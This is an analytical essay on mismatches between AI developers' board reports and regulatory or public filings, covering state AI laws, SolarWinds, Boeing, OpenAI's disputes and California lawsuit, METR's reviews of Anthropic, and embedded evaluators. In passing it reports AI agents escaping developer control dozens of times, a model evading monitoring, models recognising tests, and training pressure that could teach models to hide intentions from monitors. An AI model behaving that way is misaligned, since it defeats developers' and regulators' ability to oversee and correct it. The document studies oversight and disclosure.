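Management would also have trouble keeping the annex from a director, because Delaware law gives directors the right to inspect company records. Management can control how directors read the annex, and a board might reasonably ask one technically trained member to study it and report back. The other members then depend on that person, so the annex should hold only the details of how the defences work. If the hired attackers had reached the weights, that fact would belong in the core report, where every director would see it.

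## What risks arise when the board and the regulator are told different things?

Risks arise when the accounts diverge, meaning that the board report differs materially in fact, judgement or timing from what a regulator or the public receives. A company can cause a divergence by making a false statement or by leaving something out. Most differences between accounts of a model's risks are harmless. For example, directors who leave the technical security annex to one colleague know less than that colleague, but they still learn whether the defences work.

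| | Acceptable difference | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Directors read the exact scores, customers a rounded figure | Directors read that staff tested an earlier version of the model, customers that they tested the released one |
| Judgement | The AI Office gets the full argument for accepting a risk, directors a page | Directors read that the risk is moderate, the AI Office that it is low |
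| Timing | Directors hear a result in January, the state in its April summary | Directors learn in March that a filter fails, and the company tells customers until May that it works |
| Omission | The public report leaves out the name of a pathogen | The state's summary leaves out that the model got round the company's monitoring |

In doubtful cases, a difference between the board report and the regulatory filing is probably material if a director would vote differently after reading the filing, or if an official would open an inquiry after reading the board report.

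The board report and the transparency report can differ without anyone being dishonest, because two people may write them in different weeks, from different drafts, without reading each other's work.

### "Cannot be ruled out" and "was not reached"

Suppose each group in the uplift study had 20 people. Nine people with the model wrote a plan that the biologists judged workable, compared with four who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 18 percent of the time, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual 5 percent standard. But the study is also consistent with a large effect, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from roughly minus 3 to plus 53 percentage points.

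Management tells directors that the company's threshold for biological risk "cannot be ruled out". The transparency report states that the threshold "was not reached".

Whether the public statement is false depends on how the framework defines the threshold. If the threshold is meaningful help to novices, the company does not know whether the model has reached it, but has publicly claimed to know. If the threshold is a statistically significant difference between the groups, the statement is literally true, but most readers would still take it to mean that the model gives little help, which the study did not show. This definition also rewards weak tests, because a smaller study is less likely to find a significant difference.

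A literally true statement could still break the state laws, which ban materially misleading statements as well as false ones. Neither law defines "materially". In securities law, the US Supreme Court treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a court could adapt that test to the readers of a transparency report. Whether "was not reached" is misleading would then depend heavily on the evaluators' own estimate of the chance that the model had crossed the threshold. The phrase is a fair simplification if they put that chance at 2 percent, but a hospital or a legislator would surely want to know about an estimate of 40 percent.

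Calling its statement an opinion might not protect the company. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, that a sincere opinion can still mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect it to include. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company is in a similar position if it announces that a threshold was not reached when its study was too small to show whether it was.

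The good-faith exception requires both honesty and reasonableness, and the company would probably have to prove them. It would help if the company could show that it defined the threshold before it had the result, that the person who approved the public wording had read the evaluators' memo, and that a scientist agreed the wording was fair. "Was not reached" would also be reasonable if the company had repeated the test with 200 people per group between the board meeting and the release and found almost no difference between the groups, though directors should hear about the new result too. An email asking staff to make the paragraph "less alarming for customers" would badly damage the company's case.

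The company could avoid this problem by giving the board and the regulator the same sentence: "The study found no statistically significant difference but was too small to rule out meaningful help, so we applied the safeguards for models above the threshold."

### When officials know less than directors

The first risk is weaker enforcement. An attorney general who reads that a model did not reach a threshold has no reason to ask whether the company applied the safeguards for models that do. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

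The state has since had trouble getting information even by subpoena. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is not public how many of these events OpenAI's directors knew about, or when. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

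Even a company that answered every question might not have to report such events to officials, for the same reasons that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web.

Emergency planners also depend on what developers tell the state. Suppose directors read that an internal model has become much better at attacking the control systems of water plants, while the company's summary for the state reports "no change in overall risk". The company may believe both statements are true because of its safeguards. But the Office of Emergency Services would not know to warn water companies, which might need months to repair old equipment. If someone stole the model, the water companies would have lost that time.

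The effect on public trust is harder to measure. If people later learn that a company told its board and its regulator different things, they have a reason to doubt its other statements, including accurate ones. The discovery may also hurt more candid competitors. Employees who notice a discrepancy may not report it. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. None of the frontier developer employees who responded was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The paper does not give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried.

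### When directors know less than officials

The regulator could instead be told more than the board, which is quite likely in the EU. The AI Office might read transcripts in which the model identified the uplift study as a test, while the single paragraph given to the directors left them out. The directors would then approve the release with more confidence in the result than the evidence supports. The AI Office may receive its copy only on launch day, too late to correct this.

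Such a gap could also support an oversight claim against directors under Delaware law, which requires them to try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. A filing would prove that the company had the information and was able to report it. Directors could answer that managers had kept it from them, which is a good defence to the charge that they ignored a warning but a weaker one to the charge that they never set up a system.

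In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs to their superiors or the board. An executive who told the AI Office about a serious danger but deliberately kept it from the directors could therefore be sued personally.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds' directors won the shareholder suit over their oversight of cybersecurity, but the company then faced a federal case about what it had told the public. From 2017, the company claimed in a "Security Statement" for customers on its website that it limited employees' access to what their jobs required and enforced strong passwords. Internally, however, an engineer warned in 2018 that the company's remote access was "not very secure", and Timothy Brown, who later became chief information security officer, said in presentations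 that its critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state".

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on July 18, 2024. He found the company's blog posts and podcasts too vague to mislead investors and its formal risk warnings adequate. He also rejected the SEC's theory that poor cybersecurity had broken the rules on accounting controls. But he let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed against both defendants, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement's claims about access and passwords were untrue and that Brown knew it. The claim could proceed even though the company had written the statement for customers, because investors could read the website too.

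The SEC dropped the case before trial on November 20, 2025, and cannot sue again over the same claims. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. SolarWinds had separately paid $26 million to settle a suit by investors.

An AI developer's transparency report is also a public web page that someone could compare with internal assessments. The SolarWinds ruling suggests that specific claims, such as "only 40 employees can access the weights", carry more risk than general ones about taking security seriously, which gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague. The state AI laws are stricter than securities fraud law in one respect. The SEC had to allege that SolarWinds acted knowingly or recklessly, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such requirement, only the exception for statements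 that were honest and reasonable.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing staff misled a regulator while the company's directors had no regular way of hearing about safety. The 737 MAX's MCAS software could push the plane's nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after MCAS did this repeatedly because of faulty data from a single sensor. The crashes killed 346 people.

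The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much training pilots needed for the new plane. According to the facts Boeing accepted in its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, two of its technical pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA had understood, but did not tell the FAA group responsible for training. That group left MCAS out of its final report, so airlines' manuals and training materials did not cover it.

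Boeing's directors had no committee on the safety of its planes, and no rule required managers to report to them about it. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let shareholders' oversight claims against the directors proceed. She found it reasonable to infer from the complaint that the board had made no good-faith effort to monitor safety before the first crash, and had then treated that crash as a public relations problem. The directors first discussed the crash on an optional call more than three weeks later. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, so the claims never went to trial.

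The criminal case took longer. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of that was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to adopt and enforce adequate measures to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors and the company then reached a new $1.1 billion agreement that did not require a conviction, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

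A better board report might not have exposed the pilots' misconduct. The Justice Department found that senior management had not facilitated it, so the executives who wrote to directors may not have known about it. But after the first crash, a safety committee could have asked what the FAA knew about MCAS and compared the answer with the engineers' files.

Much of the case does not carry over to AI. The FAA has to approve an aircraft before airlines can fly it, so deceiving its staff changed a decision that the law required them to make. No official in California, New York or Brussels has to approve a model before its release. Boeing was charged with a federal crime against a federal agency, while the two state AI laws provide only civil penalties. Crash investigators can also usually use flight recorders to reconstruct what a plane's software did. If someone used a model to help make a weapon,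 it could be much harder to show how much the model contributed, or that a franker report would have changed anything.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote in its own announcement that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions anyway. Altman's post therefore implied that the model had reached the threshold, which the announcement presented only as a possibility.

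The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities. The framework required these safeguards for models with high cyber capability. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. Tests and internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had found that this model could not.

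OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that OpenAI claimed in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Her article presents the Midas Project's findings, so it is one party's account, but anyone can check the two passages.

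If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI could argue that its public claims of compliance were honest and reasonable. But in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the good-faith exception covers only statements, not the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still have broken them. If OpenAI's explanation in the safety report changed what the framework required, rather than clarifying it, the company also owed the public a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

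The board report would be useful evidence, but it is not public. If directors had read in it before the release that the safeguards did not apply, and why, the report would support OpenAI's account. If they had read that the safeguards applied but were not ready, it would badly undermine that account.

In February, the California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. In September, the office was still monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

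The argument returned after the Hugging Face attack. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models involved had worked independently for days, which seemed to satisfy the condition OpenAI had relied on in February. Several experts thought the models had also reached the framework's highest level, "critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The head of the Midas Project agreed, but conceded that the definition was open to dispute because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and pointed to its review of the incident.

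### Two sets of promises

By July, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, and Nolan described the older Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Anthropic did something similar just before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary.

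A company that has both a detailed voluntary policy and a separate legal framework can more easily give its board and the public different accounts. Directors might read that the company departed from the policy while the public reads that it complied with the framework, and both statements would be true. Such a company should at least name the document it means whenever it claims compliance. Misleading claims about the voluntary policy could still be illegal, because the state laws cover any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

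Gallagher also describes a dispute over which model a company had tested. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied, then added that it had carried out further ones. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspected, based on the timing and the scores, that users had been working with an unannounced model. A board report that identified the exact version in use would show whether they had.

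### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. In the November lawsuit, California calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims that it found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's own monitoring tool raised the alarm and that its staff then told Hugging Face. The accounts may describe different moments, since Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that alarm without knowing who was responsible.

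California based its two claims on older laws, one banning unfair and fraudulent business practices and the other covering public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also seeks up to $2,500 per defendant per violation. If a court counted each of 80 loss-of-control events as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on that basis.

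An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Investors as another audience

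A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its risks to investors, who can sue if the description is misleading. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have done this for years. Anthropic is preparing to join them. On November 10, 2026, it amended its registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public.

Companies write transparency reports to reassure customers, but they list risks for investors in these filings to protect themselves from later complaints that they gave no warning, so their lawyers tend to include everything that could go wrong. Anthropic warned in its amended statement that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Within days, four advocacy groups quoted that passage in a lawsuit against Anthropic and four other developers (Irreplaceable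 Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

A company can tell investors how bad a catastrophe would be and still tell regulators that its risk is acceptable, because the second statement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. Readers will compare the two statements anyway, so the core report should estimate both severity and likelihood.

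Warnings can mislead if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. According to a shareholder suit, Google staff warned executives in a 2018 memo that disclosing a privacy flaw in the company's social network would bring regulatory scrutiny. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court revived the suit in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents had already escaped its control dozens of times should not write only that they "could" do so.

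Directors face a greater risk of liability in a public offering than under Delaware's oversight rules, because investors who buy shares under a materially false registration statement can sue them without showing bad faith. To escape liability, directors must normally show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. That would be difficult to show if the AI Office had the transcripts from the uplift study and the directors had never asked for them.

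Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, when the company was expected to file for a listing, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT, the Associated Press reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). If a court accepted a claim like that against a listed company, shareholders could sue over the same documents. Boeing paid the SEC $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had publicly vouched for the 737 MAX after an internal review found that MCAS posed a safety problem.

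Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed American company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rules cover incidents on the company's own systems, so they might apply to agents that seize control of a developer's internal software, but less clearly to an attack on someone else's. The company must also explain each year how its board learns about cybersecurity risks. If it tells investors that a committee receives regular briefings, a court can check that claim against the dates and contents of the briefings.

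## Who can check that the accounts agree?

Someone has to compare the board report with the regulatory filing to find where they differ. Directors normally see the board report, while officials see the filing. The executives who see both have usually written or approved them, so they would be checking their own work. Internal auditors who answer to the board would be better suited to the task, as would outsiders with access to the company's records.

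### Internal audit

An internal audit team tests whether a company's controls work and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Banks and listed companies have long had such teams. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers need them too, partly because directors otherwise depend on senior managers for their view of the risks. The EU code names the head of internal audit as someone who could give the board assurance.

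Internal auditors don't build models, sell them or run the safety programme, and the head of audit can go to the directors without asking the chief executive. This access offers weak protection if the chief executive alone can dismiss the head of audit, so the profession's standards involve the board in that decision.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine four choices a developer would face: what the auditors cover, who they are, how often they work and what they may see. They describe three levels of coverage:

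| Level | What auditors test | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests detect dangerous capabilities and filters block harmful output | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection of weights, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, accuracy of external disclosures | Slowest | Low |

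Auditors can compare a board report with a filing mostly through documents and interviews, but this kind of governance audit can miss technical failures. Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017, yet hackers broke in through a known flaw that it had not fixed. Similarly, auditors might confirm that directors and the AI Office read the same description of a filter without learning that the filter doesn't work.

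A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the systems and keep sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may suspect them of being lenient with colleagues. An outside firm looks more independent but knows less about the company and must receive sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues consider the most flexible option to be a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists and can withhold the most sensitive files from those specialists.

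Timing is a harder problem for internal auditors. Most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year, while AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, but in the hypothetical release on March 1, 2027, directors approve the core report only 11 days earlier. Internal auditors therefore could not review every filing before it went out. Other staff would have to compare the accounts each time, and the auditors could test a sample of those comparisons later.

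Auditors normally expect to see everything, but a developer has good reason to restrict access to its model weights. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. If managers still withhold something important, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance. To compare documents, the auditors need the board papers and the regulatory filings but not the weights, and the board can guarantee access to both sets of documents in the auditors' written mandate.

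Schuett identifies three limits of internal audit: it slows work down; its value depends on individuals, few of whom know both AI and auditing; and senior managers can influence the team informally even when it formally reports to the board. Informal influence matters most here, because managers may want the differences between accounts that auditors are supposed to find. In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telephone company, discovered that the company had disguised about $3.8 billion of expenses. Their head, Cynthia Cooper, has said that the finance chief asked her to delay the audit. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, which a less determined auditor might not have done.

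### A reconciliation, step by step

Accountants reconcile two records of the same money, such as a ledger and a bank statement, by matching the entries and explaining whatever is left over. A developer could treat its board report and its filings the same way:

1. **List the claims.** Someone who wrote neither document lists every statement that could change a director's vote or lead an official to open an inquiry.
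2. **Trace each claim to evidence.** The reviewer finds the test, log or decision behind it and checks the date and the model version. They then work in the other direction, from the evidence to the documents, because a finding that everyone left out will not appear in a list of claims.
3. **Compare the wording.** The reviewer puts the sentences from the board report and the filing side by side.
4. **Explain each difference.** A later date, a lawful redaction or a narrower legal definition can be a good reason. A wish to sound reassuring is not.
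5. **Correct what nobody can explain.** If the correction affects the board report, directors must see it before they rely on the old version.
6. **Sign.** A named officer confirms that the work is complete.

For the March 2027 release, part of the reviewer's sheet might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Board report | Filing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Workable plans from 9 of 20 people with the model, 4 of 20 without | "Cannot be ruled out" | Transparency report: "was not reached" | No good reason; change the public sentence |
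| Version tested | Log shows more training after the tests | Staff tested the release version | Model Report: staff tested an earlier version | Correct the board report and ask directors to reconsider |
| Staff with access | Access lists | 43 on February 5 | State summary: 51 on March 31 | Both correct; state the dates |
| Monitoring | Model evaded the monitor twice in January | Describes both episodes | State summary: no mention | Add the episodes to the summary |

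The state summaries are not due until April 30, so the reviewer would have to keep the sheet open for two months after the release.

The signing officer needs to have read both documents and have the power to stop a filing. A chief risk officer who does not also run product development would be a sensible choice. The statement could be short: "I have read the board report and this filing. The attached sheet explains every material difference I know of between them."

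Some lawyers would rather not create such a sheet because an attorney general could use an unexplained difference in it against the company. But a completed sheet would be some of the best evidence that a statement qualifies for the good-faith exception in both state laws.

### What a signature adds

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to certify every quarterly and annual financial report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially misleading statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. They also state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. A separate section makes knowingly certifying a false report a crime,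 with up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act is wilful. An officer of an AI developer could similarly certify to regulators what the directors have been told.

The evidence on whether certification improved reporting is mixed. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) studied the first certifications, which the SEC ordered from large companies in the summer of 2002, and found that investors barely reacted. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose slightly when their chief executives certified. Banks are hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from a signature. If so, certification might also be more informative than usual at an AI developer.

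Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often changed their actual operations to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research spending. An AI developer might respond similarly. If an officer had to certify the wording of a test result, managers could choose a smaller or easier test whose result was simpler to certify.

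John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed a decade of research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but found only weak evidence that the act was the cause. The act also created a regulator for auditors and made many companies have their controls audited, so the effect of executives' signatures is hard to isolate. Signatures do not stop a determined fraud either. The finance chief of HealthSouth, a hospital company, certified false accounts in 2002 and later pleaded guilty to doing so, while a jury acquitted its chief executive.

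### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public checks on a developer's risk reports come from METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR read the report with and without redactions, along with a critical review by another Anthropic team. It also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, then tried to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It was able to conduct only one interview, and found no substantial inconsistencies in it.

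METR's questions changed one important claim. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of text that staff monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones.

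In 2026, METR twice examined how Anthropic described a survey of its staff. The company had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three had originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. METR called Anthropic's wording somewhat overstated because those five changed their answers only after the company followed up with them.

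Even that was slightly wrong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was also "less than 50 percent", so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

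METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation during the model's months of public use. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey. A director who had read only "none of the participants" would have had the same false impression as the public.

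METR could find these errors because it saw the material behind the public text. For the March review, it also compared five redacted passages with the originals and found that the redactions had little effect on its conclusions. But the evidence METR lists in these reviews includes no board papers or regulatory filings. It could therefore tell that a public statement differed from the survey, but not whether directors or California officials had received an account that differed from both.

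Anthropic also kept the power to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, though it let METR disclose that they were under way. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block their publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot. METR considers it an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required companies' approval for some reports. But until participants approved the use of their confidential information, they could still withdraw without a public announcement, and METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

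Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not yet done so. The trust could ask for the review to also cover the papers that directors received.

### Compliance reviews and audit laws

METR reviews whether a model's risk is as low as the developer claims. A third-party compliance reviewer checks whether the developer has kept the promises in its framework. A developer might pass one review and fail the other, for example if it released a safe model without the outside evaluation it had promised.

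Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed such reviews in 2025. According to Gomez and colleagues, reviewers under this proposal could draw on organisational documents, including board minutes; written procedures; interviews and incident records; and technical material such as logs. Under its previous policy, Anthropic promised an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. A reviewer with the minutes could see what directors heard about a risk, but would also need the regulatory filings to compare the accounts, and a review of the framework alone might not cover those filings.

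Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits of developers from 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer follows its framework, they may have no reason to compare its board report with what it told California or the AI Office. A developer could ask them to make that comparison in the same engagement, since they would already be examining much of the evidence.

New York dropped its audit requirement before the RAISE Act became final, but accounts differ on when. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original bill required audits and yearly reports to the attorney general, and that an amendment removed the audits before the governor's final negotiations. According to Mondaq, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 still required audits.

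In California, where SB 53 also lost its audit clause, two bills introduced in 2025 proposed rules for auditors and certifiers. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers' safety measures, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such rules could make auditors more trustworthy, but an auditor would still need both the board report and the public disclosure to find differences between them.

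Officials who already hold a filing could use their powers to demand the board report and compare the two. They don't need the company's consent, but they are unlikely to do this for every model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to get access to a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access". Altman responded on September 12 by pledging that OpenAI would do the same.

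Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is understaffed and has social ties to AI companies' employees. The comparison with banks is weak on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

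Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, but Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work.

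OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and two of the assessors have published the length of their pilots:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it; four months |
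| Goodfire | How models change during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception; six weeks |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what the team could not check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for both the public and OpenAI.

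These assessors have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

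Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI dismissed three people in the weeks after the pledge, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, evaluators depend on staff who feel safe telling them whether the board received a softened account.

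OpenAI's announced assessments cover models, training and monitoring, but not whether its board papers match its filings. Even full employee-like access might not reveal a mismatch, because most employees never read either document. Anthropic's pledge is broader, since its evaluators are supposed to verify that the company keeps its commitments. The evaluators would have good reason to ask for both documents, and Anthropic could make clear that they may see them by naming both in the access agreement.
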